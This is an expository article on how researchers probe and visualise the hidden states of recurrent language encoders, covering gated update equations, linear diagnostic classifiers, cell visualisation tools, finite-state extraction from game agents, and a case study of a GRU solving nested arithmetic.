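# Probing what recurrent language encoders retain about composition, meaning and earlier input

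## Recurrent encoders, hidden states and diagnostic probes

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The items can be words, musical notes, sensor readings or an agent's successive views of a game. In the mid-2010s, recurrent networks were a standard tool for machine translation and speech recognition. Most language models since then have used the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 that can access every earlier item directly. Recurrence returned to language modelling with state-space models such as Mamba, and it is still common in agents that must act on incomplete information.

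A recurrent encoder is a recurrent network used to condense a sequence into a vector, called the hidden state. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier input, and its numbers are unlabeled. To find out what they encode, researchers can plot them, train a small model to predict a known fact from them, or change them and observe the effect on the output.

### A state of fixed size

Every recurrent network repeats one update:

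```
h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)
```

Here x_t is the item at step t, written as a vector, h_t is the hidden state after reading it, and f is a function whose trained weights are the same at every step. The starting state h_0 is usually all zeros. In a language model, as *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes, the network turns each word into a vector, updates the state, and uses h_t to compute a probability for every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the actual next word, but nobody specifies what the state should store.

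The state has the same size after ten words as after ten thousand, which limits how much it can hold. Suppose the network must read a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D and then repeat it. Once the input has ended, the output depends only on the state, so a state with |S| possible values can produce at most |S| of the D^L possible strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use this in *Repeat After Me* to prove that the network gets more than a fraction 1 − |S|/D^L of the strings wrong.

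A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 16 bits, so the state could hold about 2,000 tokens. But training may never produce weights that use this capacity. When Jelassi and colleagues trained recurrent models on strings of up to 50 symbols, accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length.

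Most tasks do not require verbatim copying. Knowing whether the subject was plural helps a model predict a verb much more than knowing the exact wording of the previous paragraph. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) treat compressing context into a smaller state as a fundamental problem of sequence modelling. Recurrent architectures differ mainly in how they control what enters the state and what stays there.

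### Simple networks and gated ones

The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, has the plainest update:

```
h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)
```

W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The network recomputes every unit (one number in the state) at every step, so information about an old input lasts only as long as U carries it from each state to the next. Such networks are also hard to train over long distances, because the signal that links an error to an input many steps earlier usually shrinks exponentially with the distance.

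Gated networks address both problems. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each step, that multiplies some other quantity and so lets more or less of it through. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, dates from 2014 and has two gates for every unit of the state:

```
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)
n_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b)
h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ n_t
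```

The function σ maps its input into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate r_t scales how much of the old state enters the calculation of the new content n_t. When r_t is near 0, the network computes n_t as if the sequence had just begun. The update gate z_t controls how the old state and new content are mixed, so a unit keeps its old value when z_t is near 0 and takes the new one when z_t is near 1. A unit whose update gate stays at 0.01 still has 37 per cent of its old value after 100 steps, while one whose gate stays at 0.1 has practically none.

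Papers differ on whether z_t multiplies the old state or the new candidate state. The equations above follow Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, apart from the offsets b. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, multiply the old state by z_t instead, so in their plots an update gate near 1 means the unit is keeping its value.

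The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older (1997) and carries two vectors, a cell state c_t and a hidden state h_t. In the form that De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification*, set beside the GRU, it reads:

```
f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)
i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)
o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)
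n_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ n_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The forget gate f_t scales the old cell content and the input gate i_t scales the new. Because these gates are independent, an LSTM can keep all its old content and still add to it, whereas a GRU discards old content in proportion to what it writes. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell shows in h_t. When that gate is closed, a value can stay in the cell for many steps without affecting h_t, and a researcher who looks only at h_t will miss it. Strobelt and colleagues use "hidden states" loosely for both the cell vector and h_t, and found the cell states easier to work with.

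Gates improve recurrent networks on some tasks but not others. On raw speech in sequences of 8,000 samples, Chung and colleagues measured a test error (average negative log-probability, where lower is better) of 7.62 for a network of plain tanh units, 1.26 for an LSTM and 0.88 for a GRU. On polyphonic music, the three performed similarly. Twelve years later, De Carli and colleagues found that neither the LSTM nor the GRU consistently outperforms the other in the literature.

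### The Mamba update

A state-space model drops the tanh between one state and the next, which makes the update linear in the old state:

```
h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t · h_t
```

A_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, B_t sets how the current input enters the state, and C_t sets how the layer produces its output y_t from the state. Earlier state-space models used the same coefficients at every step, but Mamba's depend on the input. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) explains that the layer computes a positive number Δ_t from x_t and sets A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned constant, negative in practice. A large Δ_t pushes A_t towards 0, so the current token replaces nearly all of the old state, while a small Δ_t leaves A_t near 1 and adds little from the current token.

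The step size Δ_t acts as a gate. If the state is a single number with A = −1 and Δ_t = ln(1 + e^a), where a is a weighted sum of the input, then exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^a) = 1 − σ(a). With g_t = σ(a) and Gu and Dao's formula for the input coefficient, the update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t-1} + g_t x_t, which mixes old and new in the same way as a GRU. However, GRU and LSTM gates read the previous state as well as the input, while a Mamba layer computes its gate from the current token's vector alone. In deeper layers, that vector can carry some context because earlier layers add to it.

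Each Mamba layer has its own recurrent state, and these states are large. The dimensions that Yarden and colleagues list for an 8-billion-parameter model imply that each of its 56 layers carries about a million numbers from token to token, compared with 15 for the GRU that Hupkes and colleagues trained on arithmetic.

### How to build a probe

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a separate model that predicts a chosen property from a network's internal activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general scheme, in which the original model f maps an input x to an output y, and the probe g maps an internal representation of x to a property z that f never had to output.

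The researcher freezes the network's weights, runs it on a collection of sequences, and records the hidden state at each step. Each state gets a label, such as "the subject is plural" or the running total of a sum, and the probe is trained on these labelled states. For a yes-or-no property, the probe is usually linear. It computes a weighted sum w · h_t + b and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on sequences that weren't used to train it. Whole sequences have to be held out because neighbouring states within a sequence can be nearly identical.

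Hupkes and colleagues kept their probes linear so that the probes would only read out information the network had already computed. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself from raw traces of the input. A probe's score is also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label or probing an untrained network. Some researchers add control tasks with random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise.

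A toy case shows the procedure at work. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct a GRU whose state has only two numbers, v and w, and whose gates always stand at one half:

```
v_t = ½ v_{t-1} + ½ tanh(x_t)
w_t = ½ w_{t-1} + ½ tanh(2 w_{t-1})
```

Each step brings new input into the number v and halves the weight of everything older. The input has no effect on the number w, which stays at 0 if it starts there and likewise at about 0.96.

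In this example, each input is +1 or −1, chosen by coin toss, and v starts at 0. The inputs +1, −1, −1 then take v to 0.38, −0.19 and −0.48. The latest input adds or subtracts 0.38, and all earlier inputs together contribute less than that, so v always has the same sign as the latest input. A linear probe trained to recover the latest input from v therefore learns a positive weight on v and scores 100 per cent on new sequences.

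When the labels are the input one step back, the best linear probe is only 75 per cent accurate. Its accuracy drops to 62.5 per cent for two steps back and 56.25 per cent for three, and keeps falling towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The value of v still encodes the older inputs, but in smaller and smaller differences. A probe with several thresholds could recover the previous input perfectly, which is impossible with a single weighted sum. Whether a property is decodable therefore depends on the kind of probe as well as the state.

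### Decodable, lasting, used

The toy network also separates three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a probe can predict a property from the state, whether it still can after more input has arrived, and whether the network's output depends on the property. A probe can decode the latest input for only a few steps, but it can decode the starting value of w perfectly at every later step. Yet if the network's output is just v, changing w from 0 to 0.96 does not change that output.

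To test whether information about an input lasts, researchers record hidden states at increasing distances from that input and either train a new probe at each distance or apply the same probe across many steps. To test whether the network uses the information, they intervene on the state and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists reasons why a good probe score cannot replace this intervention. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

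The clearest recent demonstrations that a model's hidden state can contain information its output doesn't reflect come from transformers, but the same logic applies to a recurrent state. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in trials where a language model named the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer still identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, which is 37 times chance.

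Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervened on a language model's activations. They took a probe that reads from those activations whether the model will answer "True" or "False", and split the activations into thousands of component features. Some features mattered to both the probe and the model's answer, others chiefly to the probe. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features and 1 per cent for random ones. The model still gave well-formed answers throughout, so general damage did not cause the flips. When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the gap was much narrower, with shared features flipping 12 per cent of answers, probe-only features 8.5 per cent and random ones 1 per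 cent.

A network can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in an image model that counts objects, middle-layer activations influenced the predicted count even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. It also reports that final-layer activations had no influence, although the probe could read the count from them easily. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a property.

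### The state of an agent

For an agent, the question of use is whether the information affects its actions. A chess program can choose its move from the current board, but an agent in a maze sees only one stretch of corridor at a time and has to rely on memory for the rest. The maze is an example of a partially observable Markov decision process. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines an agent in this setting by two functions, one that updates a memory and a policy that selects an action from the current memory. In a recurrent agent, the memory is the hidden state h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), where f is the update function and o_t is the current observation.

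Information missing from h_t therefore cannot guide the action unless the current observation supplies it. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a standard test of this, the T-maze. A cue at the start of a corridor indicates whether the agent should turn left or right at the far end, 75 steps later. The cue never appears again, so the agent must remember one bit. If the state at the junction is the same after either cue, the policy must turn left with the same probability p. When the two cues are equally likely, its probability of turning correctly is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. An older remedy, giving the agent its last four observations, does not help because the cue is no longer among them at the junction. The toy unit v would not help either. After 75 halvings, the cue contributes only about 10^-23 to its value, and ordinary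 rounding would erase that contribution if other inputs kept v away from zero.

An ideal state would hold everything in the past that bears on future choices. Theorists express this as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. A trained agent's state may hold less than that, or it may hold much more that its policy never uses. Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this extra information. They left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the parts around it. These agents could recall inputs over hundreds of steps and performed competitively on most tasks, although earlier work with a different training method had found that frozen networks failed at tasks that require counting. Because a random network already retains much of its input, finding a past observation in an agent's hidden state is not by itself evidence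 that training put it there.

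## Plotting hidden units and grouping hidden states

The simplest way to study a hidden state is to watch its numbers change as the network reads. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) does this with LSTMs that predict text one character at a time, some trained on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel. The researchers printed a passage and coloured each character by the value of one cell (a single number in the LSTM's cell state) at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1. They then looked for cells whose colours tracked a recognisable feature of the text.

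### Cells for quotation marks, line length and brackets

One cell worked as a line-length counter. Its value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if", and the value of one cell rose with the indentation of the code.

The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. It could not have learned that span directly, because the error signals in training reached back only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell learned to follow shorter quotations and that the same mechanism then worked for longer ones. In their measurements, some forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, which shows that such long storage is possible. But a cell that receives nothing new needs an average forget gate of about 0.997 to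 keep half its value over 230 characters.

The researchers also checked whether long-range information affects the predictions. They compared an LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it, on the closing braces of code blocks. The LSTM did only slightly better when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. It also had a clear advantage on the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters. So information from well beyond 20 characters reaches the output. But the researchers did not switch off the counter or the quote cell, so the experiment does not show that these cells supply it.

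The networks kept much less of the wording. If an LSTM failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary", it almost always made nearly the same errors when the name reappeared a few words later.

The paper gives no count of interpretable cells. Karpathy informally estimated that about 5 per cent were interpretable, and he could not interpret a large portion of the others.

### Negation and the sentiment unit

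Quotation marks and brackets are visible in the text, but the effect of a word like "not" depends on what it modifies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) tried to plot composition, the way a network builds a phrase's meaning from the meanings of its words. They trained recurrent networks with 60 hidden units to judge the sentiment of phrases from film reviews, and drew the state after each phrase as a strip of 60 coloured bars.

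Adding "a lot" or "so much" strengthened a few of the bars. Adding "not" reversed some of them, though less clearly. The researchers also used t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. "Not good" and "not nice" correctly appeared among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Li and colleagues relate this to an asymmetry in how people use negation, long described by linguists, and conclude that the network does more than apply one fixed operation for "not". But if the vectors for "not" and "bad" are each closer to the negative words, simply averaging them would put the phrase in the same place. The plot doesn't include this baseline, so it cannot rule out that explanation.

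Li and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which measure how strongly the score for the correct label responds to a small change in each word's vector. One of these maps was misleading. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the map for the simple recurrent network put all the weight on the second clause. But the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have determined the prediction.

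The best-supported example of a single interpretable unit comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017). They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then fitted a linear probe to separate positive from negative reviews, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews with a test accuracy of 92.30 per cent, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units.

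Radford and colleagues then had the model write reviews while they held the unit at +1 or −1. At +1 it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1 every sampled review contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones ("Great little item"). The researchers suggest that the positive sentences may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The intervention clearly shows that the unit influences what the model writes, which a plot could not have established. It is less clear how reliable this influence is, because the paper prints five samples for each setting and gives no success rate.

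The state as a whole did less well on longer texts. On Yelp reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier that only counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues think the state mainly reflects the last few sentences of a long review.

### Three tools for searching the state

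Inspecting units one by one is impractical when there are hundreds or thousands. In LSTMVis, a tool by Strobelt and colleagues, the user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds every unit that stays above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that these units be below the threshold just before or just after the phrase. The tool then searches the rest of the text for stretches where many of the same units are above the threshold, and lists the 50 best matches.

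When "a very marked improvement" was marked in a language model trained on newspaper text, the tool returned only other noun phrases, and these began with different words. This suggests that the network distinguishes types of phrase, but Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" this hypothesis, so they tested it separately. They computed the on-off pattern for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus and projected the patterns onto a plane, where the two types formed separate groups.

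RNNVis, which Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) present in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, starts from single words. It measures how much each unit changes, on average, when the network reads a given word w:

```
s(w) = average of (h_t − h_{t-1}) over all steps t at which the word is w
```

For an LSTM, the tool uses the cell state c instead of h. It then groups units and words at the same time, matching each group of units with the words that affect it most. In a language model with 200 cells per layer, prepositions formed one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "could" formed another, although the model was trained without grammatical labels.

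The tool also helped to find a fault in a GRU trained on restaurant reviews, whose group of negative words lacked obvious members such as "bad" and "worst". The cause was the training data, which had about three positive reviews for every negative one. After Ming and colleagues balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.9 per cent and the missing words appeared in the group. However, because s(w) averages over all contexts, it hides some differences between them. For example, the same GRU reacted differently to "though" after praise than after criticism.

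*Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (2019) describes internal vectors by the outputs predicted from them. For each kind of vector inside an LSTM language model, including the cell state and the hidden state of each layer, the researchers trained a separate linear classifier to predict the next word. The paper's tool displays each vector as a small bar chart of the words its classifier rates most probable, so a user can see, for example, that one part of the network yields a noun while another already yields a verb.

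The researchers scored these classifiers by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The full model's perplexity was 66.5. The classifier on the final hidden state came close, at 70, but the one on the second layer's cell state was worse by several orders of magnitude. The researchers attribute this to the cell holding information for later steps as well as the current one. That is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a classifier that ignored the cell and gave all 14,787 words in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 14,787. A score in that region suggests a badly fitted classifier at least as much as a cell without useful information.

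### Lucky matches and shared units

Most of these readings rest on examples that someone picked after looking at many units. Suppose a passage has ten stretches, alternately inside and outside quotation marks, and a cell is on or off at random in each stretch. The chance that it matches the quotation marks in all ten is 1 in 1,024. In a network of 4,096 cells, the size of the one that Radford and colleagues trained, about four would match by luck on average. Luck is unlikely to explain a cell that follows quotations reliably through long texts, but it is a greater risk for vaguer readings, where the researcher decides what the cell is supposed to represent only after seeing the colours.

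A researcher can test whether a cell tracks quotations by measuring how often it is on inside them and off outside them, using text that was not used to choose the cell. Karpathy and colleagues report no such figure for their cells, and neither do Li and colleagues for their coloured bars. The 92.30 per cent for the sentiment unit is a figure of this kind.

A second problem is that most information is spread across many units. Ming and colleagues found that a word generally changed almost every unit, and that a unit could respond strongly to a set of words. Strobelt and colleagues rarely found single units with a clear meaning in text, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. They had more success with a network trained on the chords of pop and rock songs, where one unit could switch on at the start of a familiar progression and off when it resolved. Later research found another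 exception in language models, where some units track grammatical number.

A small example shows how a plot can miss information that is perfectly clear. Let a be +1 inside quotation marks and −1 outside, and let b be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and the network stores them in two units:

```
h_1 = (a + b) / 2
h_2 = (a − b) / 2
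```

Each unit is 0 half the time, and then it carries no information about the quotation marks. The best guess from either unit alone is right 75 per cent of the time. But h_1 + h_2 equals a, so a linear probe on both units is always right. Someone who colours the text by one unit at a time would see no obvious meaning in either. Newer work on transformers tries to avoid this problem by splitting activations into features that can each span many units, as Tiwari and colleagues did in the experiment on "True" and "False" answers.

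### Reducing the network to a finite-state machine

Grouping whole hidden states avoids having to choose a unit. The groups can serve as the states of a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for every current state and input. Researchers were already extracting such machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, mostly from networks that had learned to recognise simple formal languages.

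*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text classifiers. It records the hidden state after every word of the training data and compresses each state from 256 numbers to 20, keeping the directions in which the states vary most. It then groups the compressed states into 40 clusters. In its diagram, each cluster is a circle that the user can click to see its typical words, and arrows show how often the network moved from one cluster to another. One user used the diagram to work out why a classifier had put a sports story under world news. The word "football" moved the network to a sports state, but "UK" then moved it to a world-news state, where it stayed.

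To test how faithful the clusters are, the researchers compared the reduced model's predictions with the original network's on test data. The two agreed on 99.88 per cent of comments in a toxicity task, 97.04 per cent of questions in a task about insincere questions, and 85.59 per cent of articles in a news task with four topics. High agreement was easier to reach in the toxicity task because 92 per cent of the training comments belonged to one class. In the news task, the diagram is an unreliable guide to the classifier's mistakes, because the reduced model disagreed with the classifier on about 14 per cent of test articles, and the classifier was wrong on only about 12 per cent. All three figures measure agreement on final answers only, so they do not test whether the arrows correctly predict the network's next state.

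In a study with 28 graduate students, DeepSeer users gave an average of 4.3 reasonable explanations for five misclassified texts. Users of LIME, a general tool that scores the importance of individual words, gave an average of 1.9. The comparison somewhat favours DeepSeer, because the researchers had worked out the correct explanations partly by inspecting hidden states, which LIME does not show.

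DeepSeer groups hidden states after the network has computed them, and the network still runs on the original values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, make the network run on the reduced states. They record a trained game-playing agent's hidden states and its internal representations of the screen. For each, they train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The units in this layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. They then insert both autoencoders into the agent, so that its hidden states and screen representations pass through these discrete codes. If the agent's score drops, they fine-tune it to match the original agent's action probabilities.

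Finally, they run the converted agent, list every code that occurs, tabulate the transitions, and merge states that always lead to the same behaviour. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that assigns an action to each state. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) notes that the approach does not depend on whether the agent learned from rewards or by imitation.

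Koul and colleagues first tried the method on problems where they knew the right machine. In three artificial environments with four code sizes each, it recovered the exact minimal machine in 11 of 12 cases. A test on formal languages shows that a small error can badly distort the result. Checking whether a string has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s takes four states. The method found a four-state machine that was always right when it used a 16-unit code, but with an 8-unit code it found a 115-state machine that was right 96 per cent of the time.

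They then converted agents for six Atari games, again with four combinations of code sizes per game. The ranges in the table cover all four combinations.

| Game | Original score | Score of the machine | States | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
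| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Four of the machines matched or nearly matched the original agent, but the other two scored much lower. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the converted agent did not press it and ran out of time. Such moments were rare in the autoencoders' training data, so the codes did not preserve the information the agent needed at that point. A reduced machine can therefore choose the right action at almost every step and still score much lower because of an error at an important one.

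The machines that did match show how the agents used their memory. The Bowling machine has only one observation, so the agent ignores the screen. It plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which is hard to notice from watching it play. This works because the researchers used deterministic versions of the games. In the Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state from any state, so the agent responds only to what it currently sees. Its 32-unit GRU may well carry traces of earlier frames, since even untrained recurrent networks retain much of their input. A probe might decode those traces, but they don't affect how the agent plays.

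## A small network that solves nested arithmetic

Plots of single units test one feature at a time, while a probe can test whether a network's hidden states follow a whole procedure from the first symbol to the last. This requires a task with a known correct value at every intermediate point, such as arithmetic with brackets. The value of 8 − (5 − 7) depends on how the numbers are grouped as well as on the numbers themselves, much as the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine.

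Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, trained small recurrent networks on such sums and coined the term "diagnostic classifier" for their probes. The longer 2018 journal study by Hupkes and colleagues repeated the experiment with more networks and a fuller analysis.

### The arithmetic language

The language has 25 words: the whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus, minus, and an opening and a closing bracket. Every operation has its own pair of brackets, so "(ten minus (five plus three))" is a sentence whose meaning is 2. The researchers measure length in numerals. A sentence with nine numerals also has eight operators and sixteen brackets, so the network reads 33 words.

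Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs and 20 simple recurrent networks, each with 15 hidden units. The training set contained 3,000 sums for each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numerals). The test sets covered every length from one to nine, so sums of three, six, eight and nine numerals had structures that were absent from the training set. After the last symbol, a linear output layer turned the hidden state into a number, and training reduced the squared difference between this number and the correct answer. The networks received no feedback on intermediate values.

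Three of the simple networks made large errors even on sums of three numerals, and it is unclear how far the other 17 learned to use the brackets. Most of the GRUs clearly learned to use them, and their error grew only slowly with length. But they had much more trouble with some bracketings than with others. The best GRU was far less accurate on right-branching sums, such as (a − (b − (c − d))), than on left-branching ones, such as (((a − b) − c) − d). In a left-branching sum, each new numeral applies to everything before it, while in a right-branching sum the closing brackets all come at the end.

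### Project, sum and squash

The researchers also trained a network that doesn't have to work out the grouping. A tree-structured network receives the bracket structure from outside and combines a left part, an operator and a right part into one vector, starting with the innermost brackets. Here each vector has only two numbers, so the whole computation fits on a plane:

```
p = tanh(W_L x_left + W_M x_operator + W_R x_right + b)
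```

Hupkes and colleagues split the network's computation into three steps. First, the matrices project the parts. Left and right numbers land on two nearly perpendicular lines, and plus and minus point in roughly opposite directions. The network then sums the projections, and tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1.

An idealised version shows why this can do arithmetic. Suppose a left number a moves the point by (a, a) and a right number b moves it by (−b, b). Their sum is (a − b, a + b), whose coordinates are the two possible answers. The operator then pushes one coordinate so far out that tanh flattens it to about 1, leaving the other as the result. In the trained network, the results of additions did lie on the vertical line x ≈ 1 and those of subtractions on the horizontal line y ≈ 1. The next projection maps both lines back to where single numbers lie, so the network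 can repeat the step at the next level.

Six of the eight tree-structured networks identified the larger of two sums, or identified them as equal, with 98 to 99 per cent accuracy. The other two performed at chance level.

### Two ways to read a sum from left to right

A recurrent network isn't given a tree showing how the expression is nested. It reads the brackets as ordinary symbols and needs a procedure for handling each number as it arrives. The researchers wrote down two procedures that would work.

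The recursive strategy evaluates the innermost brackets first. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the pending operator, then starts again from zero. At a closing bracket, it takes back the most recently stored pair and applies the operator to the stored result and the bracket's result.

The cumulative strategy keeps one total for the whole expression and immediately adds or subtracts each numeral, depending on whether the current mode is plus or minus. A minus sign flips the mode, and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket saves the current mode, and the matching closing bracket restores it.

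The table shows how both strategies evaluate 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2). It omits the outermost brackets, which do not affect the values.

| Symbol | Cumulative total | Mode | Saved modes | Recursive result | Saved results and operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | + | none | 8 | none |
| − | 8 | − | none | 8 | none |
| ( | 8 | − | − | 0 | 8 − |
| ( | 8 | − | −, − | 0 | 8 −, 0 + |
| 5 | 3 | − | −, − | 5 | 8 −, 0 + |
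| − | 3 | + | −, − | 5 | 8 −, 0 + |
| 7 | 10 | + | −, − | −2 | 8 −, 0 + |
| ) | 10 | − | − | −2 | 8 − |
| − | 10 | + | − | −2 | 8 − |
| 2 | 12 | + | − | −4 | 8 − |
| ) | 12 | − | none | 12 | none |

After the four successive numerals, the cumulative total is 8, 3, 10 and 12, so it reaches the answer at the last number. The recursive result is 8, 5, −2 and −4, and it becomes 12 only when the bracket closes and the strategy subtracts −4 from the stored 8.

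The strategies also differ in what they must remember. Both need a stack, a list from which the last item saved is the first retrieved. With three brackets open, the cumulative strategy stores one total and three signs, while the recursive strategy stores four numbers and three signs. A stored sign can still be read despite a good deal of noise, but a small error in a stored number carries through to the answer. For a network with 15 units, the cumulative strategy looks easier to learn.

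Another advantage of keeping a cumulative total is that, at every point in a sum, it is the best available guess at the final answer. The remaining numerals are as likely to be negative as positive, so on average they contribute nothing.

### From unit plots to probes

Hupkes and colleagues first applied the methods of Karpathy and colleagues to their best GRU, colouring its 15 units by activation as it read three sums. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the mode switched from plus to minus, but the twelfth had almost no weight in the output layer. The tenth might have been tracking the scope of a minus sign. The last unit responded to minus signs but seemed to do other things as well.

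They also counted how often each gate was nearly open or nearly closed. Some units kept their old values much of the time, and a few did so more often in longer sums. Several had a reset gate that was usually closed, so they computed new content from the current symbol alone. These counts suggest that some units serve as memory, but they don't show what those units store.

The probes gave a more definite result. The researchers froze the GRU and trained three linear probes on its hidden states, one each for the cumulative total, the recursive result and the mode. Each probe had to predict a value at every symbol of a sum, producing a path of values. On 5,000 sums of nine numerals, the correlation between the predicted and target paths was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. Squaring these correlations shows that the probes captured about 90 per cent of the variation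 in the cumulative total and 27 per cent in the recursive result. The mode probe was right 98 to 100 per cent of the time on sums of up to five numerals, and 93 per cent on sums of nine.

Part of the recursive probe's 0.52 may come from overlap between the two strategies. In a left-branching sum, every bracket opens before the first numeral, so the recursive strategy never has a number to set aside and its result equals the cumulative total after every symbol. The strategies differ only on sums with a bracket to the right of an operator. Most ways of bracketing nine numerals include such a bracket, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is evidence against a simple recursive procedure.

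The cumulative strategy needs a stack of saved modes to work on nested sums, but none of the three probes tested for those modes directly. The mode probe tests for them indirectly, since the right mode after a closing bracket can depend on what the network saved earlier. Its accuracy was 93 per cent. A cruder rule ignores brackets and adds or subtracts each numeral according to the operator just before it. If plus and minus are equally common, this rule gives the right sign to about 70 per cent of the numerals in randomly bracketed sums of nine. The comparison is rough because the mode probe's figure also covers brackets and operators, but the state evidently holds more than the last operator.

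### Where the cumulative strategy fits badly

Under the strategy, the cumulative total should change only at a numeral and stay constant while the network reads brackets and operators. In the trained GRU, the value predicted by the probes instead changed smoothly, moving at every symbol. Veldhoen and colleagues suggested that a hypothesis with more gradual accumulation would fit better, and the longer study reaches the same conclusion, but neither specifies such a procedure. A GRU can easily produce this pattern because a half-open update gate spreads one number's effect over several steps.

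The first version of the study also found fairly large errors on some of the shortest inputs, in the total for single numerals and in the mode for sums of two numerals. In the longer study, the mode probe did well on all sums of up to five numerals.

The more serious misfit is that the probes for the cumulative strategy were excellent on left-branching sums but poor on right-branching ones. The 2016 version of the study describes this as consistent with the difficulty of using a large stack, because a network can process left-branching sums locally. The later version calls it inconsistent with the cumulative strategy, which relies on its stack for left-branching sums but does not need it for right-branching ones.

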